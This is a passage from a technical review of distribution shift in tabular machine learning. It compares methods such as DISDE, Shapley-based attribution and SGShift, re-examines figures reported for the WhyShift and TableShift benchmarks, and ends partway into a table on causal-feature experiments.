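| Target | 0.18 | 0.12 | 60% |

All three divisions are arithmetically correct. They differ because 0.06 of the loss occurs only when both changes happen together, and each convention assigns that part differently. If Y|X-shift had raised the error rate equally for a and b, the three percentages would be the same.

Some methods make this choice through the order of their steps. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, a 2026 paper on credit-risk models, first tests whether a change in the composition of the portfolio explains a decline in the KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones. It then tests whether covariate shift explains the decline, and attributes any remainder to concept drift. With the error rates in the example, removing X-shift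 first would attribute 0.18, or 60%, to Y|X-shift. That figure would also include any error from the earlier steps.

Cai and colleagues repeated three employment analyses with other shared distributions to check how sensitive their results were to this choice. Using the smaller of p and q made little difference. Another version keeps p + q for rows whose two frequencies are sufficiently similar and drops the rest. They advise against it because its results depended on the cut-off for similarity. In the supplement to the version published in *Operations Research*, they also derive the shared distribution whose estimates vary least in the worst case. They reject it because it failed to reflect an X-shift they had created by oversampling young people.

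This check does not cover the range in the table. In the two-value example, with equal numbers of source and target rows, all four of these distributions give a and b equal weight, so the Y|X part is 50% under each. The check supports choosing pq/(p + q) over similar formulas but gives no reason to prefer 50% to 40% or 60%.

Percentages are also misleading when the terms have opposite signs. If X-shift adds 0.10 to the error rate and Y|X-shift removes 0.05, X-shift accounts for 200% of the net loss. The terms themselves, in percentage points and with standard errors, are easier to interpret.

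### Little overlap and poor classifiers

DISDE can't be applied if the source and target have no rows in common. If they have few in common, a handful of rows gets most of the weight and the estimates become noisy. A domain classifier that confidently identifies the origin of nearly every row is a warning sign of too little overlap. Including the state's name as a column would remove all overlap between states, since no row from Nebraska could then match one from Louisiana.

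Even with plenty of data, the shared population may resemble neither the source nor the target. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the source is people aged 25 or under and the target is people aged 18 or over. The shared rows are people aged about 18 to 25, so the Y|X term covers only them. If outcomes differed among 50-year-olds, any effect would appear in the shared-to-target term and count as X-shift.

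A poor domain classifier can also cause the opposite error, where loss from X-shift is counted as Y|X-shift. Suppose the classifier learns nothing and gives every row in the two-value example a probability of 0.5. All rows then have equal weight, so the "shared" averages equal the ordinary source and target error rates, 0.14 and 0.44. Both X terms are zero, and Y|X-shift appears to cause the entire loss.

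Cai and colleagues recommend checking that the average predicted probability matches the target's share of the pool. The useless classifier would pass this check, because its average is 0.5 and half the rows are from the target. They also recommend checking for balance, meaning that the source and target rows have a similar mix of column values after weighting. The classifier would fail this check, because *a* would still make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

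According to the statistical theory behind DISDE's confidence intervals, the classifier's settings should ideally make it follow the data slightly more closely than would be best for prediction. Cai and colleagues say there is no well-known, reliable way to choose such settings automatically.

### Dependence on the model

DISDE divides one model's loss, so its results for the same shift can differ between models. For the diabetic patient from the introduction, whose probability of returning to hospital is 0.70 in the source and 0.40 in the target, Y|X-shift lowers the accuracy of a model that predicts a return by 30 percentage points and raises the accuracy of a model that predicts no return by the same amount. The hedged prediction of 0.50 has the same log-loss in the source and the target, so its Y|X term is zero.

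The Y|X term can be small even when outcomes depend on the columns differently in the two places, because the model may be insensitive to the change, or worse predictions on some rows may be offset by better predictions on others. The decomposition also requires a loss that is an average over individual rows, which excludes the F1 score, the loss in the worst-off subgroup and AUC.

### When the target is harder to predict

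Y|X-shift can raise the error rate even when the model's predictions are the best available. Suppose people with certain feature values have the outcome with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.6 in the target. Predicting "yes" is best in both, but the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. DISDE attributes the whole increase of 30 percentage points to Y|X-shift. Retraining on target data would not reduce this error, although adding a new column might.

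Cai and colleagues deal with this by applying the same three steps to regret, which is the model's loss minus the loss of the best model for that population. In the example just given, regret is zero in both places. For the diabetic patient, it rises by 20 points, the avoidable part of the 30-point loss. WhyShift's relative regret uses the same idea.

They tried this on the two overlapping age groups, with an employment model trained on the full 2018 population. Accuracy was lowest among the shared rows, presumably because it is easy to guess that children have no job but hard to tell which 18-to-25-year-olds do. Accuracy therefore rose in the shared-to-target step because older people were easier to predict, but regret also rose, meaning that the model did worse relative to one trained for older people.

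Part of this regret arises because the model under diagnosis used trees with at most two levels of splits, while the models used to approximate the best ones had up to six. The method also requires enough labelled target data to train a good model on it. Plain DISDE is meant for users who don't have that much.

### Averaging over orders with a causal graph

Shapley values, from game theory, are another way to divide the part of the loss that needs both changes. Each contributor's share of a total is the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply Shapley values to the components of a data distribution. In the two-value example, Y|X-shift is assigned 0.18 if the mix of rows changes first and 0.12 if it changes last, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15.

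This equals the DISDE result only because the source and target shares mirror each other. With source shares of 0.9 and 0.1, target shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and the same error rates, the Y|X part is 52% under DISDE and 57% under the Shapley method.

Averaging is a convention that treats both shifts equally, but it can assign part of a loss to a change that would have been harmless by itself. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a model that predicts y as a fixed multiple of x. Suppose the true multiple is 1 in the source and 2 in the target, and the model uses 1. If x has a variance of 1 and its mean moves from 0 to 2, the mean squared error rises by 5. Moving the mean of x alone would have added nothing, since the model uses the correct multiple for the source. The Shapley method still attributes 2 of the 5 to X-shift, because the wrong multiple causes larger errors when x is farther from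 0.

The method can also divide X-shift among individual columns, but this requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. If age affects vital signs, for example, the distribution of age and the distribution of vital signs at each age are separate components, so a change in the distribution of age doesn't count as a change in vital signs at each age.

The choice of causal graph can change how the loss is divided, even on the same data. If an illness becomes more or less common but its symptoms stay the same (strict label shift), a graph with an arrow from illness to symptoms attributes the whole loss to the change in the illness's frequency. DISDE, run on the symptoms, would usually find both X-shift and Y|X-shift. It can measure label shift if the user replaces X with Y in the formulas, but the user has to know to do this. Zhang and colleagues point out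 that observational data generally can't determine the direction of the arrows.

They assume that the graph is known, that the data record every variable in it, and that its components change independently. They also assume that every value a component takes in the target data occurs in the source data, whereas DISDE needs only some overlap between the two. The requirement to record every variable is especially hard to meet with tables, which often omit causes such as help at home.

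Their intensive-care example uses an XGBoost model that predicts deaths, trained on four hospitals in the Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four in the South. The researchers removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift in age. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6%. The method appears to have detected a real problem, but the correct percentage is unknown because the hospitals also had differences that the researchers had not created.

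### Naming the columns responsible

Several newer methods try to identify the columns responsible for a loss of accuracy without a causal graph. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) divide the columns into baseline facts, such as age and sex, and the rest. They first split the loss into three parts, due to changes in the baseline facts, in the other columns given those facts, and in the outcome given all columns. They measure the last part on the target's rows, which would give 60% in the two-value example.

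To score a set of columns s for its role in Y|X-shift, they ask how well a shift involving only those columns would reproduce the actual change in risk. Let Δ(x) = R_Q(x) − R_P(x), and let Δ_s(x) be the change that the partial shift would cause. The score is:

v(s) = 1 − E_Q[(Δ_s(X) − Δ(X))²] / E_Q[Δ(X)²]

The score for a set of columns is 1 if the partial shift accounts for the change on every row, and 0 if it does no better than assuming no change. Shapley averaging then turns the set scores into a score for each column.

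The method has to assume what a partial shift looks like. For a partial shift in the outcome, it assumes that the new probability depends only on the old probability, the baseline facts and the chosen columns. This would suit a hospital that starts scheduling extra follow-ups for heart-failure patients with kidney disease, but it may not suit shifts with other causes.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that predicts public health insurance. Its accuracy was 84% in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana, and they found that Y|X-shift was the main cause of the difference. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion using DISDE with an XGBoost model on the same two states, so the result does not seem to depend on the convention or the model here. Annual income was the most important column, which Feng and colleagues tentatively link to the cost of living. Another possible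 explanation is that states have different rules on who qualifies for Medicaid, and these depend partly on income.

In a second case, a readmission model was 70% accurate for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. This time most of the loss came from X-shift. Nearly every column had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages would have given the hospital little guidance. The method gave most of the weight to two diagnoses, one related to drug use and the other to mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients had reported substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to say which diagnosis mattered more.

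An average can also hide large losses. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, but much worse for some group of patients. With their method, SHIFT, the user chooses a minimum subgroup size and a loss threshold in advance. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup above that size has lost more than the threshold through X-shift or Y|X-shift. If it finds one, it tests whether a shift in one or a few columns could explain the loss.

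SHIFT tests its candidate explanations rather than assuming they are correct, but it flags a column when the test fails to rule it out as an explanation. With little data, the test can rule out few columns, so a long list of flagged columns may just reflect a small sample.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look only at Y|X-shift. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model fixed and adds a correction learned from labelled target rows:

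target score = source model's score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is typically the log-odds. A penalty pushes most of the δ values to zero, and the method reports the columns whose values are not zero. This assumes that a few columns can describe most of the change. Lyu and colleagues prefer this method to fitting separate source and target models and comparing them, because errors in both models would affect the comparison. WhyShift uses such a comparison to find the regions with the largest Y|X-shift.

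If the source model was already wrong, the correction might fix that error instead of describing a shift. A second version of SGShift therefore fits one correction shared by source and target and another for the target alone, and identifies the shifted columns only from the second. This makes the result less dependent on the model being diagnosed, provided that the model makes similar mistakes on source and target data.

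These methods can identify only columns that are in the table. In the example of the diabetic patients, the change is in help at home, which the table does not record. If older patients are more likely to have lost that help, a method could identify age, even though age has the same effect as before. The identified column is a good place to start an investigation, but it may not be the cause.

### Explaining changes in data or predictions

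*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) presents a related method that describes how the data changed. It looks for a simple rule that would move the source rows onto the target rows, for example by changing only a few columns or by moving each of several clusters by a fixed amount. The method assumes that such a rule can approximate the shift. The changes it finds may not explain a loss of accuracy, because even a large change may involve columns that the model hardly uses.

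In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate. They use the splits of a decision tree to define groups, then divide the change among shifts in the groups' shares. For a random forest, they pick the tree that leaves the least of the change unexplained. On one breast cancer dataset, the predicted rate of malignancy fell by 25.3 percentage points between the earliest cases and later ones. Across 100 trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of that change.

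The method needs no outcomes from the target, which is useful when repayment or survival will take years to observe. Without those outcomes, it can't detect pure Y|X-shift, and neither can CALD.

*TRACE* (2026) covers replacing a model trained on source data with one trained on shifted data. It gives an upper limit on how much the loss on the source can change. The limit has four parts, including a penalty for covariate shift and one for the difference between the two models' outputs. It assumes no Y|X-shift, and its tests used synthetic and image data. A user applying it to a move between states would need to check that assumption first, because the relationship between columns and outcome may well change.

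## Which shifts do the most damage

Liu and colleagues used DISDE, a method from Cai and colleagues, and found that Y|X-shift accounts for most of the accuracy that models lose on WhyShift, by a wide margin. In the same year, Gardner and colleagues found that losses on TableShift correlated with changes in how common the outcome was, and saw no clear relation to Y|X-shift. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things.

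### The seven featured pairs

For each of WhyShift's featured pairs, the table below shows how much accuracy XGBoost loses and how much of that loss DISDE attributes to Y|X-shift, as a share and in percentage points. The last column, R², is the fraction of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains when a straight line is fitted to all the configurations of the 22 methods.

| Source → target | Loss (points) | Y\|X share | From Y\|X-shift | From X-shift | R² |
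|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.0 | 0.511 |
| Income: California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 0.191 |
| Mobility: Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.371 |
| Public coverage: Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 | 0.379 |
| Accidents: California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 | 0.038 |
| Public coverage: New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.749 |
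| Income: younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 11.2 | 0.841 |

X-shift can have a large effect even when it accounts for the smaller share of a loss. The accident pair is classed as mainly Y|X-shift, but X-shift alone causes a loss of 8.6 points, more than the whole loss between Mississippi and Hawaii.

### How often Y|X-shift dominates

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs to cover a range of shares, so the seven rows can't show how common each type is. They also report how often Y|X-shift is the main cause among all pairs that lost more than eight points, but they give 80% in the introduction and 87.2% in the results section. In the results section, they add that Y|X-shift accounts for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of pairs.

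Both passages give the number of pairs as 169, the mistaken total discussed earlier, but no whole number of pairs out of 169 rounds to 87.2%. The smallest total that fits both 87.2% and 70.2% is 47, with 41 and 33 pairs. At most 105 pairs can have lost five points or more, and the only other total below that limit that fits is 94. So the well-known percentage probably describes about 47 pairs. The 80% doesn't match a total of 47 exactly and may be rounded. Both percentages appear in the first version of the paper, which Liu and colleagues posted in July 2023.

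The appendix is a better source, because it has separate counts for each of the 22 settings. It uses a lower bar, a loss of more than five points, and counts a pair as mainly Y|X-shift if that part exceeds half the loss. Adding up the settings gives:

| Task and sources | Pairs losing over 5 points | Mainly Y\|X-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income, four states | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Public coverage, four states | 115 | 104 (90%) |
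| Mobility, four states | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Taxi, two cities | 5 | 4 |
| Accidents, Texas | 7 | 7 |
| Accidents, Florida and Minnesota | 18 | 5 |
| Public coverage, later years in New York and California | 4 | 0 |

The table leaves out the two artificial age shifts and accidents from California. For California, the paper lists 22 of 31 pairs as mainly X-shift, but the 31 is the misprint noted earlier. Whatever the right numbers are, X-shift seems to dominate for three of the four accident sources. Liu and colleagues remark that, among natural shifts, X-shift is prominent only between years, but their own accident counts don't support this. The featured move from California to Oregon, at 60% Y|X-shift, also looks atypical of its setting.

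The result is much firmer for shifts between states in the census data, where Y|X-shift is the larger part in 255 of 283 pairs. The one clear exception among the 12 sources is mobility with California as the source, where Y|X-shift is the larger part in only 9 of 17 pairs.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended the attribution to every ordered pair of states, 2,550 for each of the three census tasks, again using DISDE with XGBoost. They plotted the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X parts, about a fifth of the total. Because of this selection, the plot shows how large the Y|X parts get, not how common large ones are. Each state appears in 100 of the 2,550 pairs, so one unusual state or territory affects many results.

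### Relative regret

A fall in accuracy does not always mean that a better model was available. Liu and colleagues therefore also use relative regret, which compares the source model with the best model for the target:

relative regret = (source model's error rate in the target ÷ best model's error rate in the target) − 1

In the introduction's example of the diabetic patient, the source model is wrong for 60% of target patients and the best prediction is wrong for 40%. The relative regret is 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 50%, which means the source model makes 50% more errors than the best prediction.

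Relative regret is very high, at least 155%, when a model trained on California is used in Puerto Rico. The model gets about 28% of Puerto Rican workers wrong, while answering "no" for everyone would get 11% wrong. A model fitted properly to Puerto Rico could only lower that 11%, which would raise the relative regret.

Under the age shift, XGBoost's accuracy falls from 92.6% on the mostly young source to 81.6% on the mostly older target. But XGBoost trained and tested on ordinary Californian workers, who are also mostly over 25, is only 81.4% accurate. The source was unusually easy, presumably because few young workers earn more than $50,000. This suggests that most of the 11-point loss was unavoidable, although the comparison is rough because the target and the ordinary workers have different mixes of ages. Liu and colleagues instead take the loss as a sign that robust methods still suffer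 badly from X-shift.

The researchers also calculated relative regret for five splits from earlier research on fairness, using Adult, two of the census tasks, the US health survey BRFSS, and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants. In each they trained on the largest group by sex and race and tested on the smallest, for example white men and non-white women in Adult. Relative regret was small in all five, so they conclude that outcomes depend on the recorded columns in much the same way across these groups, which would make the datasets poor tests of methods meant for Y|X-shift. One possible reason is that people in both groups live under the same state rules and in the same local economies.

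Low relative regret is weaker evidence of a stable p(y|x) than it looks. When regret is measured by yes-or-no accuracy, it rises only if the better answer for a row changes. If the probability of the outcome falls from 0.40 to 0.10, "no" is best in both places and the regret is zero, but a bank that set interest rates from the old probability would be badly wrong. This problem affects Adult because so few women and Black people in it earned more than $50,000 that "no" was the best answer for most of them. Regret can also look lower than it is when the best target model, used for comparison, fits badly. That model has to be trained on the target's own rows, so the fit may be worst for the smallest group.

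The ratio also depends on how predictable the target is. Five extra errors per 100 people mean a relative regret of 50% if the best model makes 10 errors, and 17% if it makes 30.

### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

Earlier research on image models found that a model's accuracy on target data rises almost linearly with its accuracy on source data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If the same were true of tabular data, choosing a model for a new state would be easy, because the most accurate model in the source state would also be the most accurate in the new one.

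Liu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fails under strong Y|X-shift. R² is 0.75 and 0.84 for the two featured pairs that are mainly X-shift, and 0.04 to 0.51 for the other five. In a further comparison in the July 2023 version of their paper, which keeps California as the source, R² is 0.501 for South Dakota, where Y|X-shift makes up 65% of the loss, and 0.191 for Puerto Rico, where it makes up 89%.

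The relationship is not consistent, though. Among the five pairs that are mainly Y|X-shift, the taxi pair has the largest Y|X share and also the highest R², while the accident pair has the smallest share and an R² near zero. R² also depends on which configurations the researchers tried. Even on the same pair, a set of models ranging from useless to excellent will usually give a higher R² than a set of well-tuned ones.

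The mobility results are an exception to the pattern. The three tree methods are about 80% accurate in Mississippi and 71% to 72% in Hawaii. The five versions of DRO are only about 76% accurate in Mississippi but over 78% in Hawaii, so the order reverses. DRO's lead in Hawaii may have little to do with robustness, because its models may be giving nearly everyone the same answer. Their scores there hardly vary between repeated runs (78.6% with a standard deviation of 0.0 for one version), as one would expect from such models. Most young adults stay at the same address, so a model like this can do well wherever few people move.

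Gardner and colleagues describe a linear trend between source and target accuracy in TableShift, with a correlation of 0.81, or an R² of about 0.66. They pool tuned methods over 15 tasks, some easy and some hard, whereas Liu and colleagues keep the task, source and target fixed and vary only the model, so the two results can both be right. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to know the relationship within that task.

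The relationship between models' source and target accuracy varies a great deal across individual TableShift tasks. On College Scorecard, CatBoost has the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, while IRM has the lowest in the source and ties for the lowest in the target. On the HELOC credit task, CatBoost is less accurate than a constant answer in the source (72.7% against 74.5%) but 15 points more accurate in the target. Picking the model with the best source accuracy would have worked well on College Scorecard and badly on HELOC.

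### What TableShift measured

To explain the gaps themselves, Gardner and colleagues gave each task a score for each type of shift. The score for a change in the outcome's frequency is the squared difference between source and target:

Δy = (frequency in source − frequency in target)²

On the public insurance task, 22.4% of people in the source and 63.6% in the target have coverage. The squared difference between these rates, Δy, is 0.17, the largest in the suite. Across tasks and models, the performance gap between source and target has a correlation of about 0.7 with Δy (the paper gives 0.70, 0.71 and 0.73 in different places).

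This correlation depends on a few tasks. For the tuned trees, the published figures give a correlation of 0.73 between the size of the gap and the plain, unsquared difference in frequency. Without the four tasks whose gaps exceed ten points, the correlation over the other 11 is 0.19. Dropping extreme cases usually weakens a correlation, but here it leaves very little. Hypertension and College Scorecard make the same point. The outcome becomes about 18 points more common in both, and the trees lose 4.4 points on one and 11.2 on the other. (The paper appears to have swapped the Δy values for hypertension and diabetes. The two tasks have nearly equal gaps, so the slip hardly affects the correlation.)

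Some of the relationship is also arithmetic. On childhood lead, sepsis and HELOC, most methods score the same as a model that gives every case the same answer, and that model's gap equals the change in the outcome's frequency.

Gardner and colleagues also report that source accuracy and Δy together explain more than 99% of the variation in target accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which ASSISTments has a gap more than twice that of public insurance but a much smaller Δy. Refitting the regression to XGBoost's published accuracies on the 15 tasks, with the two Δy values corrected, gives an R² of 0.77. It rises to 0.99 only if one measures variation from zero instead of from the average accuracy, as some software does when a regression has no intercept. The reported figure probably comes from this calculation.

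The researchers measured X-shift with an optimal transport distance, roughly how far the source rows must move to match the target rows. It ranges from 1.3 for childhood lead to 64 billion for deaths in intensive care. This range presumably reflects the units and the number of columns more than the severity of the shift.

Their measure of Y|X-shift has a more serious problem. They trained a neural network on the source, ran unseen source and target rows through it, and recorded the activations, meaning the numbers that one of its layers computes for each row. They then compared the two sets of activations:

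distance = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2√(Σ_S Σ_T))

Here μ_S and μ_T are the average activations in the source and the target, Σ_S and Σ_T describe how the activations vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula uses no target outcomes, so the distance is another measure of X-shift, computed from a network's activations. If the rows are the same in both places and only the outcomes differ, the distance is zero, however large the Y|X-shift.

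So the lack of a clear relation between this distance and the gap is not evidence against Y|X-shift. Gardner and colleagues warn that their measures are approximate and can't establish causes. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between this distance and the one for X-shift, and suggested that X-shift might therefore drive the part of the gap that the outcome's frequency doesn't explain. But the two intensive-care tasks, which use the same hospital table, have values in the tens of billions on both measures, far above any other task. Two such points are enough to produce a correlation close to 1.

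A better measure would use the outcomes. Reddy and colleagues describe the mutual information between the outcome and the domain given the columns. It measures how much knowing the domain, such as a person's state, adds to a prediction once the columns are known. It is zero when there is no Y|X-shift.

### Label shift is also Y|X-shift

Even with better measures, a link between losses and the outcome's frequency would not contradict WhyShift, because strict label shift nearly always changes p(y|x) too. Suppose a table has one column, the result of a medical test that is positive for 90% of people with an illness (its sensitivity) and negative for 70% of people without it (its specificity). The model predicts illness whenever the test is positive. The illness then falls from 50% of people in the source to 20% in the target, while the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

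| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are ill | 50% | 20% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of illness after a positive test | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Probability of illness after a negative test | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of the best rule | 80% | 80% |

The model's target accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. The best rule in the target is to call everyone healthy, because even people who test positive are more likely to be healthy than ill. The model makes 26 errors per hundred people and the best rule makes 20, so the model's relative regret is 0.26/0.20 − 1 = 30%.

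AUC (with ties counting half) stays at 0.80, because it doesn't depend on how many people are ill.

In TableShift's terms, this is a label shift with a loss of six points. DISDE would classify it as Y|X-shift. The Y|X term adds 12 points to the error rate, and the X terms remove six because the target has fewer positive tests, which the model gets wrong most often. Y|X-shift therefore accounts for about 200% of the net loss.

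The two descriptions may well overlap in the real data too. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, DISDE assigns 89% of the loss to Y|X-shift, and the share of workers earning over $50,000 falls from 41% to 11%. If this were strict label shift, the model could easily be corrected by multiplying each person's predicted odds by about 0.18, the odds of earning over $50,000 in Puerto Rico divided by the odds in California. The corrected model would predict "yes" only for workers whose original predicted probability was above 0.85. Neither paper reports whether this correction would recover the lost accuracy. If it didn't, the shift would not be strict label shift, and the relationship between people's columns and their incomes would have changed in a more complicated way.

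A change in the frequency of high incomes doesn't by itself show Y|X-shift, because X-shift can cause it too. High incomes are presumably more common among the older Californians, but DISDE attributes none of the performance loss in that case to Y|X-shift.

### Why HELOC loses accuracy but little AUC

The HELOC task has the second-largest gap in TableShift, −22.58 points. But when Loza and colleagues tested tabular foundation models on it in 2026, AUC fell by less than the 0.06 they found for childhood lead. A change in the share of borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments could explain both results. That share is about a quarter in the source and 57% in the target. A model can rank borrowers moderately well and still classify nearly all of them as safe, because few in the source have an estimated risk above one half. Most of those predictions are wrong in the target, even if the model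 ranks borrowers as well as before.

The −22.58-point gap is also strange. It is the gap for LightGBM, whose accuracy falls from 64.7% on the source test set to 42.1% on the target. Calling every borrower safe would have been more accurate on both, at 74.5% and 43.1%, but would have had a larger gap of −31.4 points. CatBoost's gap is −14.5 points. The source test set has only 278 people, so the reported gap has a standard error of 2.9 points. Most of the loss on this task seems to come from where the models set the threshold for calling a borrower risky, and little from a failure to tell risky borrowers from safe ones.

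This is still an inference from two studies of different models, neither of which published both measures. Gardner and colleagues reported accuracy, and Loza and colleagues reported AUC. The AUC in the source was only 0.70 to 0.74, so the ranking was not very good even there. Calculating both measures for the same model would be a simple check.

HELOC is not a label shift in the strict sense, although Loza and colleagues call it one. Gardner and colleagues split the borrowers into two groups by one column, an outside estimate of credit risk, and no value of that column occurs in both groups. The distribution of columns within each outcome is therefore completely different between the groups, whereas a strict label shift would leave it unchanged.

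The type of shift depends on whether the model can use the estimate column. All the borrowers come from one dataset, so with the estimate included, two people with identical rows are always in the same group. That makes the split a pure X-shift with no overlap, and DISDE can't be applied. A tree trained on the source has no examples with low estimates, so it can't learn how they relate to risk. If the column were removed, borrowers with identical values in the remaining columns would probably be riskier in the target, and the same split would become a Y|X-shift.

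A shift can do harm even when AUC is stable. A clinic that can test only the hundred children at highest risk needs a good ranking and can ignore a change in overall frequency. But a lender who sets interest rates needs accurate probabilities. In the medical example, the probability of illness after a positive test fell from 0.75 to 0.43 with no change in AUC. AUC can also fall under X-shift simply because the people in the target are more alike and so harder to rank.

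### How far the finding generalizes

The claim that Y|X-shifts hurt most is well supported in one situation, when a model trained on one state's census records is used unchanged in another. Even there, the counts include only pairs of states where accuracy fell by more than five points. A Y|X-shift can also leave accuracy unchanged or raise it, for example if outcomes in the new state are easier to predict. The finding is therefore about what lies behind large losses, and doesn't measure how often a Y|X-shift causes one.

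The cut-off also matters. If the percentages do describe 47 pairs, eight of them have a Y|X share between 50% and 60%. In the two-value example used earlier to explain DISDE, an equally valid choice of weights lowered the share from 50% to 40%, so some of these eight might fall below 50% under different weights, but most of the 47 would stay on the same side of the cut-off.

All the state-to-state pairs come from one survey in one year, with 9 to 21 columns. The accident data have 47 columns, on weather and road conditions, and X-shift is the larger part of the shift for most sources. One explanation is that a table with more columns leaves out fewer causes of the outcome, so less of the shift comes from unrecorded causes. Another is that weather makes it easy to tell Minnesota from Florida. Few rows would then occur in both places, and DISDE would count any difference in outcomes on the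 other rows as X-shift. The published counts can't separate these explanations. The taxi data have only seven columns and show mostly Y|X-shift, which fits either explanation, but they include only five pairs.

There is little evidence about which shifts do the most damage in medicine and credit. WhyShift's original datasets cover neither field, and TableShift covers both but has no usable measure of Y|X-shift. In the hospital case that Feng and colleagues analysed, most of the loss for heart-failure patients came from X-shift, but those patients were a subgroup defined by a diagnosis, so a large change in the recorded columns was to be expected.

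In many real cases, the damage may come from several types of shift at once. Local wages, for example, influence both which jobs people hold and what those jobs pay, so switching to data from a poorer state changes the mix of rows, the frequency of high incomes and the relationship between a person's recorded features and their income.

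## Experiments that change the columns or add data from the target

A method such as DISDE can suggest what kind of shift caused a loss of accuracy, but it can't show that a particular remedy would work. A more direct test is to change one thing, such as a column or a batch of training rows, retrain the model and measure its accuracy on the target data again.

### Adding a missing column

If Y|X-shift comes from a cause the table doesn't record, recording it should recover some of the lost accuracy. Cai and colleagues tested this with a random forest that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on 2018 census records from West Virginia, and it was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Using DISDE, they attributed much of the loss to Y|X-shift. When they added an education column and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

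They had created this shift by leaving education out of the original table. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. The experiment shows that restoring a known missing column works, but an analyst facing a real loss would have to guess what was missing, and it might not have been recorded. Education also helps predict employment in any state, which probably accounts for some of the nine points.

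Liu and colleagues came closer to the analyst's situation when they studied the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Using an algorithm described below, they first looked for the workers whose chances of a high income differed most between the two places. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs usually require good communication, so they suspected that language mattered. The ACS asks how well people speak English, but the income task leaves the answer out, so they added it back. The table shows XGBoost's accuracy before and after this change.

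| Columns | California | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| With English proficiency | 81.5% | 79.7% |

The paper reports a loss of 10.3 points before and 2.1 after, slightly more than the 9.6 and 1.8 calculated from these accuracies. The improvement is large either way, and target accuracy rose for all 22 methods.

The new column barely improved accuracy in California, so anyone choosing columns by source accuracy would have left it out. It may help in Puerto Rico because Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, and many more workers in Puerto Rico speak little English. The model would then correctly predict fewer high incomes in Puerto Rico, though the local economy may explain the lower incomes there more than language does.

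The small remaining gap also makes the model look better than it is. Answering "no" for every worker in Puerto Rico would be 89% accurate, and the model still makes nearly twice as many errors as that.

Adding English proficiency brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, presumably because nearly everyone there speaks English well. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, which seems right because it covers only one column and two targets. Still, it suggests that a benchmark's choice of columns can affect the gaps it measures. TableShift's income task has 23 columns, including English proficiency, according to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*.

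### Keeping only the causes

In that paper, Nastl and Hardt tested the opposite idea, that a model might carry over better with fewer columns. The reasoning is that causes should work the same way everywhere, while other correlations may hold only where the model learned them. The researchers used 16 tasks: every TableShift task except HELOC, plus one on the use of health care and one on poverty. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to classify the columns:

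- Causal columns almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- Arguably causal columns include all of these, plus columns that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too.
- Anti-causal columns are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

Of the 25 columns in the diabetes task, four counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity, diet and exercise. Poor diet can contribute to diabetes, but a diagnosis can also lead someone to eat better. The six anti-causal columns included high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

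For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 methods with 50 configurations each. On all 16 tasks, in both source and target, the best models with every column were at least as accurate as the best with only causal columns, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, the causal models did little more than give everyone the same answer. The shift gap was also significantly smaller with all columns on seven tasks. The one clear exception was deaths in hospital, where the causal models had a smaller gap because they predicted the more common answer.

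The loss in target accuracy from dropping columns varies a lot between tasks. The published plots span about one percentage point of target accuracy for diabetes and about 20 for income. Reddy and colleagues later ran five methods on eight TableShift tasks with the same three sets of columns. The table gives their average target accuracies in percent, for randomly chosen rather than tuned settings.

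| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
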